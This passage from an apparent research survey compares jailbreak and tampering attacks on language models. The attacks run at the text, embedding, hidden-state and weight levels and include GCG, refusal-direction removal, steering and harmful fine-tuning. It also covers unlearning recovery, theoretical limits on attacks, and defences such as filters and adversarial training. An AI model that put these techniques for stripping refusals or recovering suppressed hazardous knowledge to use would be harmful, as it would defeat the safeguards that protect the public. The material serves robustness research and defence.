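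Two fine-tuning attacks were tested, one using LoRA and the other training every weight. The better of the two matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a text attack that it kept secret from most of the researchers. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat that one on 60 models.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, but embedding and hidden-state attacks were more useful for predicting the results of text attacks. They tended to recover more knowledge from the models where text attacks also recovered more. This correlation doesn't show which kind of attack is stronger, because an attack that recovered exactly half as much as GCG from every model would correlate with it perfectly. The text attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations involving tampering attacks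 varied more and were generally weaker.

The count of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the models come from eight training runs that started from the same weights, so many are closely related. The text attacks were also weaker than usual. GCG ran the model at most 25,600 times to find one suffix for all the questions, a tenth of the runs it was originally allowed for a single request. PAIR also had to write one suffix for all the questions instead of a new prompt for each. Stronger searches would probably have narrowed the gap, though the results for the secret attack suggest that they wouldn't have closed it.

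### Why forgetting differs from refusing

In one test, Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models for a single step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless papers can't have taught a model that much hazardous biology, so these six methods must have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

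Text attacks have more difficulty recovering suppressed knowledge than bypassing a refusal. A model that refuses a request still has the ability to answer it, and a jailbreak often only needs to get a compliant answer started. Several of the unlearning methods instead train the model to produce scrambled or misdirected hidden states whenever the suppressed topic comes up. Rewording a question doesn't change its topic, so the hidden states probably stay scrambled. Changing the weights can undo the scrambling for every question at once.

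Attacks had nothing to undo in the original model, which answered the multiple-choice questions without them. The best tampering attack raised its score by only one point. The best text attack raised it by five, perhaps because the text attack helped the model handle the exam format.

Che and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on refusal, using nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests and the ninth to comply with everything. On all eight refusing models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks, using at most 64 harmful examples, beat the best of the same five text attacks.

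The tampering attacks did not generally beat a sixth text attack, Cascade, a private method from the company Haize Labs that spreads its attack over several turns of conversation. The weight-level attacks' lead on refusal therefore depended on which text attacks the researchers included. The five weaker text attacks again had to find a single addition that worked on every request.

### Scoring the usefulness of an answer

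Che and colleagues scored the refusal experiment with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It contains 313 harmful requests and a scoring method that gives little credit for compliant but useless answers. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

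"Refused" is 0 or 1. The method rescales the two ratings from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 1 scale. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.5)/2=0.625$. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both. An average of 0.8 could come from perfect answers to 80% of the requests or from fairly good answers to all of them, so it isn't equivalent to an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%.

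Souly and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.077, while keyword matching was off by 0.580 and nearly always scored answers too high. They traced part of this overscoring to the fact that jailbreaks can make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse.

To separate a jailbreak's effect on refusal from its effect on ability, they gave 37 text jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin rarely refused to begin with, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions.

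More capable models seem to lose less of their ability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on tasks that required only recall. Measuring lost ability may therefore matter less when comparing text attacks on the strongest models than it did in 2024.

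### TamperBench and the cap on lost ability

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters against eight fine-tuning attacks and one embedding attack. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings. Fine-tuning can damage a model far more than a badly written prompt can, and the damage stays in the weights, so they discarded any combination that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they kept the combination with the highest StrongREJECT score.

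Results for Qwen3-8B show why Hossain and colleagues needed this cap. The original model scored 59% on MMLU-Pro, so an attack had to leave it with at least 53%. When they ignored the cap and chose the full fine-tuning settings that looked most harmful, the score fell to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing among the exam's ten options. StrongREJECT can miss this damage because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, which makes it of little use to an attacker who wants working instructions.

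With the cap in place, the six harmful fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 on StrongREJECT, and every model had at least one attack that scored above 0.74. LoRA averaged 0.81, almost the same as full fine-tuning at 0.82, although it trains far fewer parameters. The attack with the highest average adds a jailbreak framing to each training request, again combining text with a change to the weights. Harmful training in French averaged 0.76.

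The other two fine-tuning attacks used only harmless text from books. They averaged 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The absolute scores depend on which model rates the answers. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the general language model they had used with a smaller one trained for the task, the malicious average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell to 0.76.

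In TamperBench, the embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But it ran at one fixed setting, with 100 optimisation steps, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. Each fine-tuning attack got the best of up to 40 tries. Schwinn and colleagues had earlier reported success rates near 100% for embedding attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used 500 steps and likewise found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed" against every defence it tested. The defences differed only when the attacker was limited to a fraction of each vector's coordinates. TamperBench's mild result is probably due more to its settings than to any weakness of embedding attacks.

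Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models with LoRA on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The larger models were therefore no harder to attack this way.

TamperBench includes no text attacks, but results from Souly and colleagues allow a rough comparison. On Llama-3.1-70B, a slightly newer model, no single text jailbreak averaged more than 0.74. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request raised the average to 0.96, about the same as fine-tuning. At these scores, the model gave detailed answers to almost every request. Fine-tuning achieves this with one modified model, without the need to find out which jailbreak works on which request.

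### Comparing one level with the next

Dubey and colleagues provide the best comparison of attacks at the levels above the weights, testing their random embedding noise and five earlier attacks on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table covers the three models that rarely complied without an attack. NeuroStrike prunes neurons, and LatentFusion blends the hidden states of a harmful request with those of a similar harmless one.

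| Attack | Level | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 13% | 16% | 12% |
| I-GCG | Text | 44% | 78% | 65% | 62% |
| Soft prompt | Embeddings | 58% | 95% | 75% | 76% |
| Random noise | Embeddings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LatentFusion | Hidden states | 9% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Refusal direction removed | Hidden states | 92% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
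| NeuroStrike | Components | 87% | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Attacking embeddings worked better than attacking text on all three models. The soft prompt's 14-point lead over I-GCG fits the earlier evidence that the search is easier when an attack can use any vector. But this gap is weak evidence of how soft prompts compare with the best text attacks, because I-GCG is only one method and isn't consistently strong.

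Attacks on hidden states were not consistently more effective than attacks on embeddings. Removing a refusal direction worked better than the soft prompt on two of the three models and trailed it by one point on the third, but random noise did better than both. LatentFusion did worse than the text attack on every model and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

The noise attack's perfect score is somewhat inflated. Dubey and colleagues gave the other methods 20 runs per request but let the noise attack continue until it had broken every request, which took up to 160 runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After 20 runs, it had broken 93% of requests on that model and 100% on the other two. The researchers also chose the noise strength for each model by testing several values on a sample of harmful requests.

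Some of the remaining gap involves borderline requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the requests on which only the noise attack succeeded asked for a treatment plan for AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia, and a bot that recommends investments. Cautious and unsafe answers to these requests can differ only in degree, so the verdict depends heavily on the judge's threshold.

Attacks on components and hidden states performed about equally well, with NeuroStrike scoring two points lower than removing the refusal direction. Neither this result nor SAHA's in *Depth Charge* shows that targeting smaller parts of a model by itself makes an attack more effective.

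Weight-level attacks have their clearest advantage in recovering suppressed knowledge. For bypassing refusal, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that fine-tuning could be less effective than removing the refusal direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of requests and removing the direction succeeded on 99.0%. With TAR training, the figures were 50.4% and 83.0%. Both are weight-level attacks, since Kuo and colleagues removed the direction by editing the weights, which required no training.

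The size of that lead is uncertain. In the main experiments, on the same benchmark, the same kind of edit succeeded on 85% of requests to the ordinary model and only 26% with TAR. Those experiments tried 96 versions of the edit, one for each combination of 32 layers and three strengths, and counted a request as a success if any version worked. On a model with another defence, at least one of the 96 versions worked on 73% of requests, while the best single version, chosen on separate requests, worked on 58%. If the ordinary model's 99.0% also came from 96 tries and would fall by the same proportion with only one, a single edit would succeed about as often as fine-tuning.

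## Why more access should help an attacker, and what the argument leaves out

The measurements so far don't rank the attack levels consistently. A simple mathematical argument still gives a reason to expect more access to help an attacker. The argument holds for every model, but it is much too weak to establish the depth claim.

### Every prompt is also an embedding attack

The embedding table turns each prompt into a grid of vectors. An attacker who controls the embeddings can enter the same grid directly, and the layers then compute the same answer. If $\mathcal A_{\text{text}}$ is the set of prompts up to some length, $\mathcal A_{\text{emb}}$ the set of embedding grids up to that length, and $J(a)$ the chance that attack $a$ succeeds, then

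$$\mathcal A_{\text{text}}\subset\mathcal A_{\text{emb}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{text}}}J(a)\;\le\;\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{emb}}}J(a).$$

The best embedding attack is therefore at least as good as the best prompt.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, extend the same reasoning to prefix-tuning, which trains vectors for some extra positions at every layer, whereas a soft prompt has them only at the input. An attacker can copy a soft prompt by running the model, recording the hidden states at the soft prompt's positions after each layer, and using them as the prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that the copy is exact when each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, as in nearly all chat models, and the request keeps its position numbers. One recording works for all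 requests because the soft prompt comes first and its hidden states don't depend on what follows. To copy a suffix, the attacker would need a new recording for each request, since the request comes before the suffix and affects its hidden states.

An attacker who can overwrite one layer's hidden states at every position can reproduce any embedding attack. They run the embedding attack, record the hidden states at that layer, and write them into a run on the plain request. They have to keep overwriting while the model generates its answer, because in the layers below, each new position attends to hidden states that still come from the plain request.

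Someone who holds a model's weights can also use any attack that requires less access, so their best attack is at least as good as the best one available to someone without the weights. It may be no better, though, because ReNeLLM, a text attack, averaged 98.7% in tests by He and colleagues, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

### Where the inclusion fails

A deeper attack is guaranteed to work at least as well as a shallower one only if it can do everything the shallower one can, and most published attacks are much narrower than that. Steering, for example, usually adds the same vector at every position. If a jailbreak prompt changes the hidden state at one position by $(1,0)$ and at another by $(0,1)$, no single added vector can reproduce both changes.

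A size limit has the same effect. If an attacker may move each embedding by at most a distance $\epsilon$, and the nearest useful token is farther away than that, the attacker can't reproduce the token swap. An attack on a fixed set of heads can move the residual stream only in the directions those heads write to. For one head in Llama-3.1-8B, that is at most 128 of 4,096 dimensions.

A text attack can therefore beat any of these internal attacks. On Llama 2 with its default system prompt, for example, GCG beat Arditi and colleagues' weight edit, which applied one fixed change to the model and left the requests as they were. An attacker who could also choose the prompt freely could again do at least as well as one limited to text, but researchers usually test internal attacks on plain requests.

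The inclusion can also fail when one attack has to work on many requests. For $N$ requests,

$$\max_{a}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i(a)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a}J_i(a).$$

If one soft prompt works only on request 1 and another only on request 2, each scores 50%, while an attacker who picks a separate attack for each request scores 100%. A universal soft prompt can therefore do worse than text prompts tailored to each request.

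### Searching strings and searching vectors

The inclusion argument is about the best attacks that exist, but an attack success rate measures the attacks that somebody found. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens. An attacker who had tested a trillion strings every second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4\times10^{29}$. Strings are also discrete, so the attacker can't move towards a better one through continuous changes.

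Twenty embeddings of 4,096 numbers each give an attacker 81,920 values to adjust. That is far more freedom than GCG allows, but the attacker can adjust all the values at once by following the gradient, which is why Schwinn and colleagues' search was so much shorter than GCG's.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even for a single request and answer, deciding whether a prompt of limited length can reach a given loss is NP-complete. For the proof, they constructed a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, so that finding the right prompt also solves the puzzle.

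This result concerns the worst case, and chat models are not built to encode puzzles. GCG and PAIR regularly find prompts that work on ordinary models. People who write framings by hand also avoid searching most of the $10^{102}$ strings, because they start from language that the model already handles well. Gradient descent on embeddings is not guaranteed to find the best attack either, since it can stop at a point where no small step improves the attack.

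The search argument implies that attacks on text should do worse than attacks at any deeper level. But embeddings, hidden states and weights are all continuous, so it gives no reason to expect success to keep rising as the attacker goes deeper. In Dubey and colleagues' results, both embedding attacks beat the text attack, but the hidden-state attacks brought no consistent further gain, which looks more like a single improvement over text than a steady rise with depth.

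### How much one vector can control

If a model always picks its most probable token, changing one input token among $V$ gives at most $V$ different answers. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which changing one input vector can give every possible answer of $N$ tokens, of which there are $V^N$. The vector simply stores the answer, one token per coordinate:

$$s=\left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V},\dots,\frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right).$$

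In a hand-designed model with a vocabulary of ten tokens, the vector $(0.2, 0.7)$ produces the answer "token 3, token 8". In LLaMA-7B, a real model, trying all 32,000 tokens gave 24,426 different completions, while an incomplete search over vectors found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this kind of control. Fort calls the vectors "activations", but changed them directly after the embedding layer in all the detailed experiments, so these are embedding attacks. Each attack altered the vectors at the first $a$ positions of a random text until the model continued with a random target string, exactly as specified. The longest string that the attack could force about half the time grew in proportion to $a$:

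$$t_{\max}=\kappa a.$$

One vector controlled about 120 output tokens on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. For comparison, Fort attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing input tokens one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position.

| Pythia-70M | Changing vectors | Replacing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens controlled per input position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Bits the attacker sets per position | 8,192 | 15.6 |
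| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

A vector gave about 200 times as much control as a token but contains more than 500 times as many bits, so text was 2.6 times as effective per bit. Fort attributes this to the model having learned from tokens, not from arbitrary vectors. The exact ratio is uncertain because the model may not use all 16 bits of each number, which would make vectors look less effective per bit than they are, and because the token search made only one pass, which probably underestimated the effectiveness of text.

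Fort also attacked later layers and says, without giving figures, that this "works equally well". This again suggests that the attacker gains from having continuous values to adjust, not from attacking later layers. However, none of the models had refusal training, and a jailbreak doesn't need one exact string.

### What added vectors cannot do

Vectors placed before a request draw attention away from it in the same way as added tokens do. If one added vector has the value $v_0$ and takes a share $\alpha_{i0}$ of the attention at position $i$, a head's output changes from $o_i$ to

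$$o_i'=(1-\alpha_{i0})\,o_i+\alpha_{i0}\,v_0.$$

The output moves towards the fixed point $v_0$, while the ratios of attention between the request's tokens stay the same. Fine-tuning can change those ratios because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts and prefixes can call up or combine skills from pre-training but can't teach a task that requires new attention patterns. The formula describes only a single layer, but in later layers the attention pattern can change because the hidden states have changed.

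Many added vectors can do much more than one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved that a suitable soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function from a broad class of smooth ones. The soft prompt works like a table of examples, and the layer averages the entries, giving the most weight to those closest to the input. This doesn't contradict the limit on attention ratios, because the added vectors hold all the information. The attacker therefore needs a longer prompt or larger vectors.

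The 2025 survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* noted that nobody had explored the corresponding question for discrete functions. Yu and colleagues have since proved that text prompts have a limit that soft prompts lack. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can give every possible combination of answers in response to text prompts of limited length. Petrov and colleagues' simplest case suggests why. There are $V^V$ ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, but only $V$ choices for a single token added to the prompt.

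These limits matter less for jailbreaks than they seem to, because the model usually has the skill already and the attacker will accept any of a huge number of harmful answers. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also argue that prompting has limits that only changing the weights can overcome. This might help explain why weight attacks did so much better at recovering "forgotten" biology, although the model already had that knowledge in suppressed form.

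### Some input for every output

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that transformers of the usual design are surjective when the attacker controls the input embeddings.

The proof uses the fact that each part of a layer adds something to the running total $x$ and normalises its own input first. It computes $g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where the normalisation $\mathrm{LN}$ keeps vectors within a fixed size, so the added term can never be longer than some bound $M$. For a target $y$, define

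$$F(x)=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

This function maps the ball of radius $M+\lVert y\rVert+1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some $x^\ast$ in the ball satisfies $F(x^\ast)=x^\ast$, and rearranging gives $g(x^\ast)=y$. The same holds for a sequence of vectors and for a stack of layers. Refusal training can't prevent this, because the proof works for any finite weights.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and 25 strings of random words. Gradient descent found input vectors that produced all 45, at about ten seconds per token. They optimised one input vector for each output token, so the model did not continue from its own output as it does in a chat.

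The theorem complicates the depth claim because, for any final hidden states a steering attack produces, some input vectors produce the same states without steering. An attacker who could set the embedding at every position, including each position in the answer as the model writes it, could in principle match any attack on hidden states or heads. The best possible attacks at all three levels would then be equally effective.

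In practice, surjectivity is a weak kind of vulnerability. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the input that produces a given output. An attacker who targets a particular output must also know it already, so he would learn nothing new by making the model produce a dangerous text. This is another reason to target only a compliant opening, as GCG does.

The result also doesn't extend to prompts, as Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge. In an idealised version of generation, they feed the first output vector $b_1$ back in as the next input. The layers can change this vector by only a bounded amount, so the second output satisfies $\lVert b_2-b_1\rVert\le C$, and most pairs of outputs can't be produced. A real model feeds back the embedding of the chosen token, so this argument doesn't prove anything about ordinary chats either.

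### Steered states that match no prompt

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between those states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. They also showed that ordinary training doesn't move a randomly initialised model into the set where the distance is zero.

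Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use the same method to ask whether any prompt can produce the hidden states that steering produces. They write the steered state at position $i$ as

$$\tilde r_i=F(\tilde r_{<i},\,s_i)+\lambda v,$$

where $F$ is the model's computation up to the chosen layer, $s_i$ is the current token, and $v$ is the steering vector with strength $\lambda$. They prove that $\tilde r_i$ almost surely equals no hidden state that an unsteered prompt produces. This holds for a random $v$ and for a difference of means. An attacker could choose $v$ specially to force a match at one position, but the match would almost surely break at the next.

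Intuitively, a model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, which produce finitely many points in a continuous space. A shift from one of these points will almost never land exactly on another.

The theorem covers adding or subtracting a vector, but not projecting a direction out. It requires smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary training. If the vector is a difference of means, each set must contain at least two example prompts, the prompts must not all have the same length, and no position may hold the same token throughout a set. Realistic sets easily meet these conditions.

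The proof also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, whereas models usually store each number in 16 bits or fewer. A hidden state of 4,096 such numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a final hidden state. Exact uniqueness therefore can't hold for long prompts on real hardware, though this doesn't mean that any prompt matches a steered state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof leaves out rounding, but they found the same pattern when they repeated their experiments on a 4-bit model.

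### The inversion tests

Mishra and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used ten harmful requests with refusal steering, and ten other questions with a vector that gives the model an evil persona.

The researchers first tried to recover prompts from hidden states with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. SipIt tries every token at the first position until one reproduces the recorded hidden state, keeps that token, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary hidden states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original request back, and the model answered it as usual.

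SipIt was almost bound to fail here because the hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so there were only as many candidates as tokens in the vocabulary. The test rules out prompts that match the steered states position by position, but a longer prompt could still lead to the same answer.

The researchers therefore also placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the request. On Llama-3.2-1B, 32 to 64 examples were enough to get past many refusals, but the hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. On the other models, the distance hardly changed. Some of the responses counted as successes may not have been harmful, because the judge only checked for refusal phrases. In one sample, the model answered a request for a hacking program with a plan to promote a secure network.

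Total distance is also a poor measure of whether a prompt acts like steering, since 64 examples change a hidden state in many ways unrelated to refusal. The component along the refusal direction would be more informative. Epifantsev and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions that text can change that component a great deal.

### The same answer from different hidden states

The theorem rules out identical hidden states, but an attacker only needs a harmful answer. A model that picks its most probable token gives the same token for a region of hidden states, so two different states can easily produce the same text.

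The theorem holds for any nonzero steering strength $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small enough, the steered model chooses the same tokens as it would without steering, although no prompt exactly reproduces its hidden states. The original request already produces the behaviour in that case, so the lack of an exact match doesn't show that no prompt can produce a behaviour.

When Mishra and colleagues told Llama-3.2-1B to copy out a steered answer, it reproduced the text word for word, but with different hidden states. This isn't a useful jailbreak, because the prompt already contained the answer. They also tried to get steered answers with an automatic prompt optimiser and with up to 15 soft tokens. Both attempts failed, which could mean either that no such input exists or that the search missed it.

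Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state. In their abstract they claim only that no prompt reproduces the same "internal behavior", which follows from the theorem. In one caption they make the stronger claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered model's behaviour, which the theorem doesn't prove.

Their more modest practical conclusion is that the success of steering does not imply that a user with only a text box could do the same. This seems right, and the best evidence for it is a comparison of attacks rather than the theorem. They tested steering and a very simple attack, which fixes the first word of the answer, on 572 harmful requests. The table gives success rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

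| Model | No attack | First word fixed | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

On five of the seven models, the two attacks' success rates were within seven percentage points of each other. The most important exception is the model in the last row, which was trained with latent adversarial training. This method disturbs a model's hidden states during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. The simple attack never succeeded on this model, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests.

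That row shows that steering can work where one particular attack fails. The model may still be vulnerable to other text attacks, because Mishra and colleagues didn't try GCG, PAIR or a multi-turn attack on it. They call the simple attack black-box, but it requires prefilling the model's answer, which an attacker can't do with only a text box. The keyword judge probably inflated the other figures too, since it counted three of the models as complying with about half the requests before any attack.

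### Can steering predict text attacks?

The theorem is compatible with Che and colleagues' finding that embedding and hidden-state attacks help predict the results of text attacks. Two kinds of attack can succeed on the same models because those models have weak safeguards, even if the attacks never produce the same hidden states.

Such a prediction would fail for the two Llama-3-8B models. Judged by steering, the specially trained version is only slightly safer than the ordinary one, with attack success rates of 0.910 and 0.990 respectively. With the first word fixed, the rates are 0.000 and 0.928. This is only one pair of models and one simple attack, so it doesn't refute the general pattern. A developer could reasonably use steering to decide which models to test first, but not to estimate how often users will succeed in jailbreaking a hosted model. Mishra and colleagues recommend that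 benchmarks report the two kinds of success rate separately.

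## How defences change which attacks succeed

A defence can change how two attacks compare. For example, steering and fixing the first word of the answer both worked on the ordinary Llama-3-8B, but only steering still worked after latent adversarial training. When an attack at one level succeeds more often than an attack at another, the difference may therefore reflect which attacks the developers prepared for.

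### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks the text going into a model or coming out of it. An input filter can't detect steering or a soft prompt, because neither changes the text of the request. An output filter can catch a harmful answer whatever attack produced it, provided the filter runs.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one of the earliest filters against GCG. It measures how improbable a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens looks to a language model, and blocks the prompt if

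$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}) > T.$$

The filter's threshold $T$ was just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench. The filter caught at least 99% of GCG's prompts on all five models. An attacker who knows about the filter can add the filter's measure to GCG's loss. With a small weight on this term, nearly all prompts got past the filter, but only 20% got past a stricter version that checks ten tokens at a time. A larger weight made the attack useless. The stricter version also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions.

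This filter does little against readable jailbreaks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) measured how much filters reduced the success rate of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The reductions are relative, so a fall from 50% to 10% counts as 80%. The improbability filter reduced the success rate by only 19%, while WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, reduced it by 80% when it read the requests.

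Reading the model's answer as well as the prompt should help a safeguard detect jailbreaks, because the answer can reveal what the prompt hides, but it doesn't always. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, found that an earlier version of Llama Guard detected only 71.6% of AutoDAN's prompts for a Llama-3-70B model from the prompts alone. But in Luo and Han's tests, WildGuard scored 71% with the answers, slightly worse than without them. Perhaps a disguised request sometimes looks more suspicious than the answer it produces.

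The strongest combination that Luo and Han recommend filters the prompt, alters it before it reaches the model, and then filters the answer. It reduced attack success by 97%, but it also lowered the score for answer quality by 9% and added about two seconds per answer. On two newer small models, it reduced attack success by 100% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 96% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The combination also blocked about 8% of a set of harmless requests written to sound dangerous. Luo and Han chose the attacks because they succeeded on undefended models, and none of the attacks adapted to the filters.

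### Training against prompts and shifted vectors

Adversarial training builds the defence into the model's weights. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. One such method, R2D2, repeatedly runs GCG and trains the model on the suffixes it finds.

Adversarial training can work well against GCG without doing much against other prompts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares a Mistral-7B model trained with R2D2 to an ordinary Mistral-7B chat model. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary model, but PAIR still succeeded on 59.9%, compared with 69.5%. Both are text-level attacks, so a defence trained against one text-level attack can still fail against another.

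The developer can also shift the model's internal vectors directly. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model before the shift and $g_\theta$ the part after it. For a harmful request $x_i$, the inner attack looks for a limited shift that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ more likely:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big).$$

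The developer then trains the weights to give the refusal $y_i$ despite that shift:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

This is embedding-level adversarial training if $f_\theta$ is only the embedding table, and latent adversarial training if it also includes some of the layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) shifted the activations at four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate size limit for each layer.

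Such training should protect the levels above it, because a rewording that changes the hidden states at the trained layer by less than $\epsilon$ produces one of the shifts that the training covers. This protection isn't guaranteed, however, because the inner attack may miss the worst shift, and a jailbreak prompt can change the hidden states by more than $\epsilon$ or add token positions that the plain request doesn't have.

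Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses a fixed recipe to shift the hidden states instead of searching for a shift. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) train the model to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction has been removed from their hidden states. They do this during part of the training, and recompute the direction every few steps because it moves as the weights change. Their comparison is the best available evidence on whether training at one level protects the others. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three judges.

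| Training | Llama-3-8B: GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Mistral-7B: GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary refusals | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| Shifted embeddings | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
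| Shifted hidden states | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Refusal direction removed (ReFAT) | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT, which trains on shifted vectors, protected against text attacks. It even beat R2D2 against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on. It also needed much less compute, since R2D2 runs the model thousands of times per training step, while ReFAT adds only half a run per step to ordinary training.

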